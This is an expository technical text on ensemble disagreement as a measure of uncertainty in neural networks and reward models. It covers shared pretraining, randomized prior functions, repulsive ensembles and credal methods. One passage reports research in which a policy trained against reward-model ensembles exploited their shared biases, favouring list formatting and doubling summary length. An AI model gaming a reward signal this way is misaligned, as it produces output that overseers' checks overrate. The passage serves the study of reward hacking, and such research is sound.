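In experiments from 2023, Abe and colleagues rewarded or penalized disagreement among ensemble members during training. Rewarding it improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks, but it made 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. Penalizing it left 74% of 149 ensembles of large networks as good as before or better. An ImageNet ensemble of three networks had an accuracy of 71.49% with ordinary training, 71.37% with a mild penalty on disagreement and 70.16% with a strong reward for it.

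Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the images on which ensembles rewarded for disagreement disagreed most, so the extra disagreement was mostly misplaced. Large networks that predict numbers were an exception and could benefit from the reward, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

They also built more than 1,000 ensembles from existing networks, some combining different architectures. Mixing architectures helped slightly, but using stronger networks helped far more, even though stronger networks disagree less.

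These results are about accuracy, but they also show that a setting in the training objective can change an ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty, as the scale of the starting weights does in the linear model.

### Members fine-tuned from one pretrained model

Pretraining a language model is expensive, so people often build an ensemble by fine-tuning the same pretrained model several times. In the linear model with two weights, this is like giving every member the same starting value of $w_2$. If that value is 0.5 and the fine-tuning data determine only $w_1$, all members predict $1.8+0.8\times0.5=2.2$ at the query. Their agreement is justified if the pretraining data determined $w_2$, but not if 0.5 depended on the pretraining seed.

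Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's responses. They pretrained five models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights, varying only the random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

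The reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. For the largest size, accuracy on pairs of summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed more when used to select the best of 16 responses. Two models with different pretraining seeds selected different responses more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed with the selecting model scored its selection much higher than models that didn't, and this gap did not disappear in larger models. Varying only the fine-tuning seed therefore missed uncertainty that varying the pretraining seed revealed.

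Eisenstein and colleagues also used the reward models to select summaries and had a larger reward model compare the selected summaries with ordinary ones. The selected summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% with five that differed in pretraining.

Even ensemble members that were pretrained separately shared some errors. Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize an ensemble's average score, and the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. When they trained a model to write better summaries, the summaries doubled in length. All the members gave these changes higher scores, so disagreement among them did not reveal the errors.

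Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out why disagreement misses such errors. Suppose each of $J$ judges makes an error $c+u_j$, where $c$ is shared and $u_j$ is the judge's own, and all these parts are independent. Then

$$\text{variance of the average's error}=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

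If five judges' errors have a shared part with a variance of 1 and individual parts with a variance of 0.25, the error of their average has a variance of 1.05, but their expected disagreement is only 0.2. If the errors are entirely individual, with the same total variance of 1.25, the expected disagreement rises to 1, but the variance of the average's error falls to 0.25.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal the shared error. If all judges give long answers an extra point, the scores look the same whether long answers are better or every judge overrates them. Only outside evidence about quality can distinguish the two cases. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as members are added to an ensemble with a shared bias, the trained language model converges to the model best suited to the biased average score.

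### How much disagreement shared training removes

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* measures the loss of disagreement when members share only the early part of training. The researchers trained small language models, copied each one at several points and continued training the copies with different data orders. If the members share a fraction $s$ of their training, the share of the spread that they lose, compared with fully separate runs, is about $0.857\,s^{0.445}$. At the points where the researchers made copies, the formula gives:

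| Share of training in common | Spread lost |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 17% |
| 12.5% | 34% |
| 62.5% | 70% |

The loss starts early. In Frankle and colleagues' image networks, by contrast, the number of images that two copies classified differently stayed roughly constant over most copying points. But the two measures differ, and the number of images on which copies choose different labels can stay the same while their probabilities move closer together.

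Fine-tuning often trains far fewer weights than the whole network contains. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, freezes the pretrained weights and trains only small matrices added to them. In the same experiments, pairs of LoRA models that started from the latest copying point had between a quarter and half the spread of pairs in which all the weights could change. Combined with the last row of the table, this means the LoRA pairs had roughly 8–15% of the spread of separately trained models.

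Other studies of networks with shared or similar starting points also find that changing the seed alone doesn't produce enough useful disagreement. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) attaches several small output networks (heads) to one pretrained language model. Heads with identical settings converged to similar predictions, and five heads with varied settings gave a better epistemic signal than 15 with identical settings. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) trains small language models to imitate a larger one and uses their disagreement to estimate the larger model's uncertainty. When the small models differed only in their random initialization, they moved toward the larger model's average prediction and their disagreement nearly vanished. Training them on different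 views of the data prevented this.

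## Randomized prior functions and other ways to add missing disagreement

If a reinforcement-learning agent has never received a reward, each member of its ensemble can fit the data by predicting zero everywhere. The members then agree that every untried action is worthless, although the agent has no data on those actions. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that bootstrap resampling doesn't help, because resampling zeros gives only zeros. They instead add a different fixed random function to each member, so that the members disagree at first and come to agree only where the data require it.

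They illustrate the defect with 11 training points spaced evenly between −1 and 1. The label is 5 at the rightmost point and 0 at the others. A plain ensemble of small networks fitted the points and showed almost no disagreement anywhere. A bootstrap ensemble disagreed to the right of the data, where predictions depend on the only nonzero label. About 35% of resamples leave that point out. To the left of the data, the ensemble's members agreed almost completely.

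### How a randomized prior function works

Osband and colleagues build each member in four steps:

1. Perturb the training data, either by adding random noise to the labels or by drawing a bootstrap resample.
2. Draw a network with random weights and freeze it. This is the member's prior function.
3. Start a second network from its own random weights, and train it so that the sum of the two networks' outputs fits the perturbed data.
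4. Use the sum as the member's prediction at every input.

Suppose the label at a training input is 0, and the prior functions of two members output 2 and −1 there. Their trainable networks learn to output −2 and 1, so both members predict 0. Far from the data, training doesn't push the trainable networks to cancel the prior functions, so the members' predictions usually differ. The members would still agree if each trainable network extrapolated well enough to cancel its prior function everywhere. The method therefore needs prior functions whose values elsewhere can't be inferred from their values at the training inputs.

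In the linear model with two weights, members that all started from zero predicted 1.8 at the query, although no observation gave any information about $w_2$. If each member is given a prior function with random weights $\tilde w_1$ and $\tilde w_2$, training adjusts the first trainable weight until it and $\tilde w_1$ add up to 3, and leaves the second trainable weight at zero. Each member then predicts $1.8+0.8\,\tilde w_2$, so the members disagree at the query, as they should. A penalty on large weights can't remove this disagreement, because it acts only on the trainable weights.

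### Exact posterior samples in linear models

For linear models with normally distributed noise, Osband and colleagues prove that this procedure produces exact samples from the posterior. Let the rows of $X$ be the training inputs, $y$ the labels and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. The prior gives each weight in $\theta$ an independent normal distribution with variance $\lambda$, and $\bar\theta$ is the vector of prior means. The posterior is then normal, with

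$$\text{covariance}=A^{-1},\qquad \text{mean}=A^{-1}\Big(\frac{X^\top y}{\sigma^2}+\frac{\bar\theta}{\lambda}\Big),\qquad A=\frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2}+\frac{I}{\lambda}.$$

Each member adds fresh noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to the labels, which gives $\tilde y$, and draws a weight vector $\tilde\theta$ from the prior. It then minimizes

$$\lVert\tilde y-X\theta\rVert^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\lVert\theta-\tilde\theta\rVert^2.$$

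Setting the derivative to zero gives the member's weights:

$$\hat\theta=A^{-1}\Big(\frac{X^\top\tilde y}{\sigma^2}+\frac{\tilde\theta}{\lambda}\Big).$$

The added noise averages to zero and $\tilde\theta$ averages to $\bar\theta$, so the members' mean is the posterior mean. Their covariance is

$$A^{-1}\Big(\underbrace{\frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2}}_{\text{noisy labels}}+\underbrace{\frac{I}{\lambda}}_{\text{random prior}}\Big)A^{-1}=A^{-1}A\,A^{-1}=A^{-1},$$

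which is the posterior covariance. Writing $\theta=\tilde\theta+\theta'$ turns this into the four-step recipe. The fixed part $X\tilde\theta$ is the prior function, $\theta'$ holds the trainable weights, and the penalty pulls only $\theta'$ toward zero.

The noisy labels and the random prior supply uncertainty about different things. Suppose the two-weight model observes the input $(1,0)$ nine times, with noise variance 1 and a prior variance of 1 for each weight:

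| Quantity | Variance from noisy labels | Variance from random prior | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| $w_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction at $(0.6,0.8)$ | 0.032 | 0.644 | 0.676 |

The figures for $w_1$ are the same as in the earlier example with nine measurements of a single number. The data contain no information about $w_2$, so the members disagree about it only because of the random prior.

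Neural networks have no such guarantee, and Osband and colleagues treat the linear result as a sanity check. In a network, unlike in a linear model, pulling the weights toward random values is not equivalent to adding a random function to the output. They tried both, and adding the function worked much better in reinforcement learning. They suggest that this is because a penalty spread over a huge number of weights has little control over a few outputs. A separate prior function also lets engineers choose starting weights that suit training.

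### Exploration when rewards are rare

Osband and colleagues tested the method in agents that learn to estimate the future reward from each action. The agents explore by Thompson sampling, following one randomly chosen ensemble member through each episode. Each member trains on about half of the recorded transitions.

In the first task, the agent starts in the top left corner of a grid with $N$ rows and $N$ columns. Each step moves it down one row and either left or right. Moving right incurs a penalty of $0.01/N$, and only an agent that always moves right reaches the reward of 1. The action that moves the agent right varies from square to square. An agent that explores at random needs about $2^N$ episodes to learn the task, and an agent that acts to avoid the penalties soon learns to stop moving right.

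The experiments used ensembles of 20 members on grids with $N$ from 5 to 60, for up to 500,000 episodes. Bootstrap ensembles without prior functions beat random exploration but failed on large grids. Ensembles with a penalty that pulled their weights toward random values also failed on large grids. With prior functions, the ensembles solved the large grids, and learning time grew roughly as $N^3$. Going from $N=30$ to $N=60$ multiplies $N^3$ by 8 and $2^N$ by about a billion. The ensembles with prior functions also did much better than an agent that earned a bonus for visiting rarely seen squares, even though that agent had exact visit counts.

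Random prior functions can help exploration even though they almost never describe a good plan. They help if at least one ensemble member predicts enough reward in an unseen state to outweigh the penalty for going there. If each member independently has a 10% chance of making such a prediction, an ensemble of 20 has an 88% chance of containing at least one member that does.

The second task was to swing a hanging pole upright on a moving cart. Each move of the cart reduced the reward by 0.1, and the agent earned reward only while the pole was balanced near the centre. No agent without prior functions, including D4PG, a leading control algorithm at the time, earned a positive reward. Osband and colleagues also found prior functions critical in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart.

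The results depended on the prior scale, a number that multiplies the random network's output. On the pole task, agents with a small prior scale soon learned to keep still and earn nothing. Agents with a large one learned more slowly because they needed more data to override the prior functions. On the grid, the researchers tried several scales and used 10. These experiments show that the added disagreement is useful, but they don't show that it is the right size. An agent explores well when its members are optimistic enough to outweigh the cost of exploring, whether or not the data justify that much optimism.

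Randomized prior functions don't always improve exploration. *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Li, 2023) tested them on a task in which the agent has to find a hidden sequence of binary choices. One wrong choice ends the episode, and only the complete sequence earns a reward. Choosing at random solved a sequence of 11 choices within 5,000 episodes. Bootstrap ensembles were more efficient, but they needed about as many episodes with randomized prior functions as without them.

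Weng and Li then trained the prior functions themselves before the task began. They rewarded each one for ranking the actions differently from the ensemble's median and for having a more curved output, and they penalized large values. Ensembles with these priors solved a sequence of 17, for which choosing at random would take about 131,000 episodes on average.

Two differences in method may explain why random priors did so much better for Osband and colleagues. Weng and Li switched to a random member at every step, so the agent couldn't follow one member's policy for a whole episode. They also don't report scaling up the random functions.

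Disagreement is harder to interpret as a measure of uncertainty when the prior functions are designed to differ. Independent draws from a prior are sometimes similar, and a Bayesian ensemble should preserve those similarities. Forcing the functions apart helps an agent explore, but the ensemble no longer represents functions in proportion to their plausibility.

### Prior functions and predictions

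Dwaracherla and colleagues tested prior functions on predictions, which show more directly than rewards whether the members disagree by a reasonable amount. They generated two-class problems from random networks and compared ensembles of 100 members with and without prior functions. On problems with 100 input variables, no ensemble clearly beat a single network at predicting one outcome at a time. Prior functions significantly improved predictions of several outcomes together, where accuracy depends on whether members disagree when they should. Without prior functions, an ensemble trained on few examples did little better at this than giving both classes equal probability.

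This test favours prior functions, because they were random networks with the same architecture as the networks that generated the problems, which made the prior close to correct. Results on CIFAR-10 are more informative, since nobody knows the right prior for photographs. There, Dwaracherla and colleagues used small random convolutional networks as prior functions and trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or all 50,000 images. Averaged over the four training-set sizes, prior functions again clearly improved predictions of several outcomes together. The improvement was larger with 100 members than with 10.

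It almost disappeared in their test with wrong labels in half of the classes, perhaps because this kind of prior function didn't suit the altered task. Evidence from dynamics models is also mixed. Random priors improved Koul and colleagues' score on one simulated robot and worsened it on another.

In the generated problems, performance depended on the prior scale, but only weakly once the scale was roughly right. Randomizing the training data as well made the ensembles more robust. It helped when the researchers used one setting for all the problems, but not when they tuned the settings for each problem.

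### Why a prior scale can't replace noisy data

If every member has a prior function but trains on the same labels, a larger prior scale might make up for the missing noise. Dwaracherla and colleagues show when this works in linear regression. If the inputs cover every direction equally and the noise is constant, the right scale gives nearly the correct posterior, but that scale has to grow with the amount of data. If the data constrain some directions much more than others, no single scale is right for all of them.

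For example, suppose the two-weight model observes the input $(1,0)$ 99 times, again with noise variance 1 and a true prior variance of 1 for each weight:

| Ensemble | Variance of $w_1$ | Variance of $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.01 | 1 |
| Prior variance 1, noisy labels | 0.01 | 1 |
| Prior variance 1, original labels | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Prior variance 100, original labels | 0.01 | 100 |

With the original labels, the user can get either $w_1$ or $w_2$ right, but not both. Dwaracherla and colleagues prove a lower limit on the resulting mismatch for ensembles whose average matches the posterior mean. The expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the ensemble's distribution is at least

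$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ln\frac{1+T\bar\gamma}{1+T\gamma_i},$$

where $T$ is the number of training examples, $d$ is the number of weights, $\gamma_i$ is the ratio of signal to noise in direction $i$, and $\bar\gamma$ is the average of these ratios. The limit is zero only if all the ratios are equal. In the example, $\gamma_1=1$ and $\gamma_2=0$, so the limit is 1.62 nats. The ensemble reaches it with a prior variance of 50.5, which makes the variance of $w_1$ about half the correct value and the variance of $w_2$ about 50 times too large.

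This is a practical problem because people usually check error bars on familiar inputs. If all the members train on the same labels, a prior scale that gives correct error bars on familiar inputs can produce far too much disagreement on unfamiliar ones.

### An estimate that is never too small

In *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*, Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues (2020) draw functions from a prior, train networks to copy them, and estimate uncertainty from the copying errors, as random network distillation does. They prove that the estimate never falls below the posterior uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian, and that it goes to zero as data accumulate.

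To see why copying errors have this property, suppose we draw a function from a Gaussian-process prior and train a neural network to copy it using only its values at the training inputs. At any other input, the guess with the lowest expected squared error is the posterior mean, and its expected squared error is the posterior variance. The network's expected squared copying error is therefore at least the posterior variance.

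Suppose the prior in the two-weight model gives each weight a standard deviation of $\tau$. A copying network that starts from zero learns the first weight of the random function but not the second, so its mean squared error at the query is $0.64\,\tau^2$, which equals the posterior variance. If the copying network instead starts from random weights with standard deviation $\alpha$, its mean squared error is $0.64\,(\tau^2+\alpha^2)$, which overestimates the posterior variance by a factor of two when $\alpha=\tau$.

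The guarantee applies to the agent that has seen no reward. When every label is zero, the trainable network in each member of a randomized-prior ensemble learns to output the negative of its prior function, so the member's prediction is the error left over from that fit. If the members train on unaltered labels, their mean squared prediction is therefore at least the posterior variance for the chosen prior. But the theorem doesn't establish that the prior is suitable. If the prior functions are ten times smaller than the real function is likely to be, an estimate 100 times too small can still satisfy the theorem.

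### The prior as a choice

The disagreement in these ensembles far from the data comes from random functions that the designer chose to add. In the two-weight model, no number of labels at $(1,0)$ can determine whether the prior weights should have a standard deviation of 0.1 or 10, but the choice changes the variance at the query by a factor of 10,000. A fair objection is that the disagreement then reflects the designer's assumption rather than missing knowledge.

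Defenders of randomized prior functions can reply that every Bayesian estimate depends on its prior where there are no data. A plain ensemble also has a prior, an accidental one set by the scale of its starting weights. Randomized prior functions make the choice of prior explicit, and they can be changed without changing the starting weights that make training run smoothly.

This is a good reply if the prior expresses what someone believes about the problem. But Osband et al. and Dwaracherla et al. tried several prior scales and kept the one that worked best. The shape of the prior functions is also an assumption. Weng and Li plotted the initial values of members with random priors across a one-dimensional range of states, and most were nearly straight lines that passed near zero in the middle. Such an ensemble initially gives little probability to wavy functions, even if its prior scale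 is large. Osband et al. leave open which prior functions suit reinforcement learning.

The labels can sometimes help set the prior's scale, as in the maximum-likelihood estimate for a Gaussian process. But if every observed reward is zero, that estimate is also zero, and the resulting prior allows only a function that is zero everywhere. This is the situation that motivated prior functions, and here the scale has to come from outside the data.

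### Pushing the members apart

Another approach makes the members repel each other during training. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, use a similarity function $k(w_i,w_j)$ that is close to 1 when two members' weights are close together and falls toward 0 as they move apart. At each step, member $i$ moves in the direction

$$\nabla_{w_i}\log p(w_i\mid D)-\frac{\sum_j\nabla_{w_i}k(w_i,w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i,w_j)}.$$

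The first term raises the posterior probability of the member's weights, and the second pushes the member away from nearby ones. An ordinary ensemble uses only the first term, so nothing stops its members from ending at the same solution. D'Angelo and Fortuin show that with both terms, the members' distribution converges to the true posterior as their number goes to infinity. The posterior still depends on a prior, so a repulsive ensemble still requires choosing one.

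Members with very different weights can compute the same function, so D'Angelo and Fortuin also tried repulsion between predictions. On a one-dimensional curve with two clusters of data, ordinary ensembles and ensembles with repulsion between weights were overconfident in the gap between the clusters. Ensembles with repulsion between predictions had uncertainty close to that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

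The results for images were less clear. The researchers trained ensembles on pictures of clothing and tested whether they could recognize handwritten digits as unfamiliar, then trained others on CIFAR-10 and tested them on house numbers. The table shows the scores for one version of each kind of repulsion, and guessing would score 0.5:

| Training images | Repulsion | Accuracy | Detection by disagreement | Detection by entropy |
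|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | None | 91.1% | 0.975 | 0.958 |
| Clothing | Between weights | 91.2% | 0.970 | 0.960 |
| Clothing | Between predictions | 91.3% | 0.980 | 0.971 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 85.6% | 0.736 | 0.843 |
| CIFAR-10 | Between weights | 85.9% | 0.735 | 0.838 |
| CIFAR-10 | Between predictions | 84.9% | 0.758 | 0.791 |

Repulsion between weights didn't improve detection by disagreement on either dataset. Repulsion between predictions improved it a little on both, but on CIFAR-10 it reduced accuracy and made entropy a much worse detector. Of the detectors in the table, the plain ensemble's entropy was still the best at detecting house numbers. The gains may be small partly because the method compares members' predictions on batches of training images, which pushes them apart where the data should make them agree and affects unfamiliar images only indirectly.

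### Spreading the weights as widely as the data allow

Ordinary training favours small weights, through both the initialization and penalties on large weights, so it may miss many functions that fit the data equally well. De Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization*, try to include more of those functions. They start from one trained network and let each weight vary randomly around its trained value, with its own standard deviation $\phi_k$. They then choose these standard deviations to minimize

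$$\text{average training loss}-\lambda\sum_k\ln\phi_k^2,$$

where $\lambda$ now sets how strongly the method rewards spread. The sum is the entropy of the weights, up to constants.

In the two-weight model, the average squared error at the training point is $\phi_1^2$. Minimizing $\phi_1^2-\lambda\ln\phi_1^2$ gives $\phi_1^2=\lambda$, so $w_1$ stays close to 3 if $\lambda$ is small. The second weight doesn't affect this error, so $\phi_2$ grows without limit. Similarly, in deep networks the method spreads a weight most widely when the unit that feeds it is almost inactive on the training data. An unfamiliar input that activates this unit produces large disagreement.

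An infinite spread is useless as an error bar, so something has to limit it. De Mathelin and colleagues show that their objective is equivalent to approximate Bayesian inference with a uniform prior over a bounded range of weights. The variance at the query is about 21 if $w_2$ can range from −10 to 10, and about 0.2 if it can range from −1 to 1, so the bounds play the same role as the prior scale. They also limit the spread after training by clipping the random changes to the weights, which lets a user include an assumption about how quickly the true function can vary.

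On a one-dimensional curve, a deep ensemble's error bars missed much of the true function. The basic version of the new method covered the function beyond the edges of the data but was still too confident in the gap between two clusters. A second version, which lets weights vary together, corrected this, but its error bars became very wide almost immediately outside the data. On a large benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs, the method ranked in the top three in every configuration, against more than 30 others. The wide spread can reduce accuracy on familiar data, so the researchers suggest using a narrower version for predictions.

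De Mathelin and colleagues also question the usual ways of checking uncertainty. In one test, networks counted vehicles in camera images, and after 17:30 water drops on the lens hid many of the cars. A deep ensemble stayed confident, and its counts nearly matched those of the human annotator, who had counted only visible cars. The new method gave large error bars. The deep ensemble would get a better standard score, but they argue that the large error bars were more appropriate, since nobody could know the true count from the images. Their argument is reasonable for the hidden cars, but applying it generally makes excessive uncertainty hard to detect. Detection benchmarks don't show whether uncertainty is excessive either, because they test only how inputs are ranked by uncertainty.

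### Training members for different shifts

A third alternative gives the members different assumptions about future data. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that disagreement from random initialization mainly reflects how sensitive training is to its seed. Their method, CreDRO, trains each member on a different share of the hardest examples in every batch. With five members and the default settings, the shares are 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100%, so in a batch of 128 images the first member learns only from the 64 with the highest loss.

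The first member is trained for a future in which hard cases are much more common, and the last for one that resembles the training data. CreDRO then records the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class. If three members give a class probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the interval for that class is 0.6 to 0.9. The set of all distributions within these intervals is called a credal set. Unlike a posterior, it doesn't weight these distributions by plausibility.

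Wang and colleagues report that CreDRO consistently beat earlier credal methods and ordinary deep ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs. It also did better at deciding which medical images to leave unclassified. The results changed little when they varied the smallest share. These results suggest that choosing the members' training conditions can produce more useful disagreement than changing the seed alone.

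The range of shifts is still an assumption, and Wang and colleagues call it "a subjective design choice". It is also narrower than a prior over functions, because the method can only change how much each existing example counts. In the two-weight model, reweighting the training point would give the members no information about $w_2$ and would not make them disagree about it. An agent whose recorded rewards are all zero would have the same problem as it does with bootstrap resampling, since the hardest half of its data would also contain only zeros.
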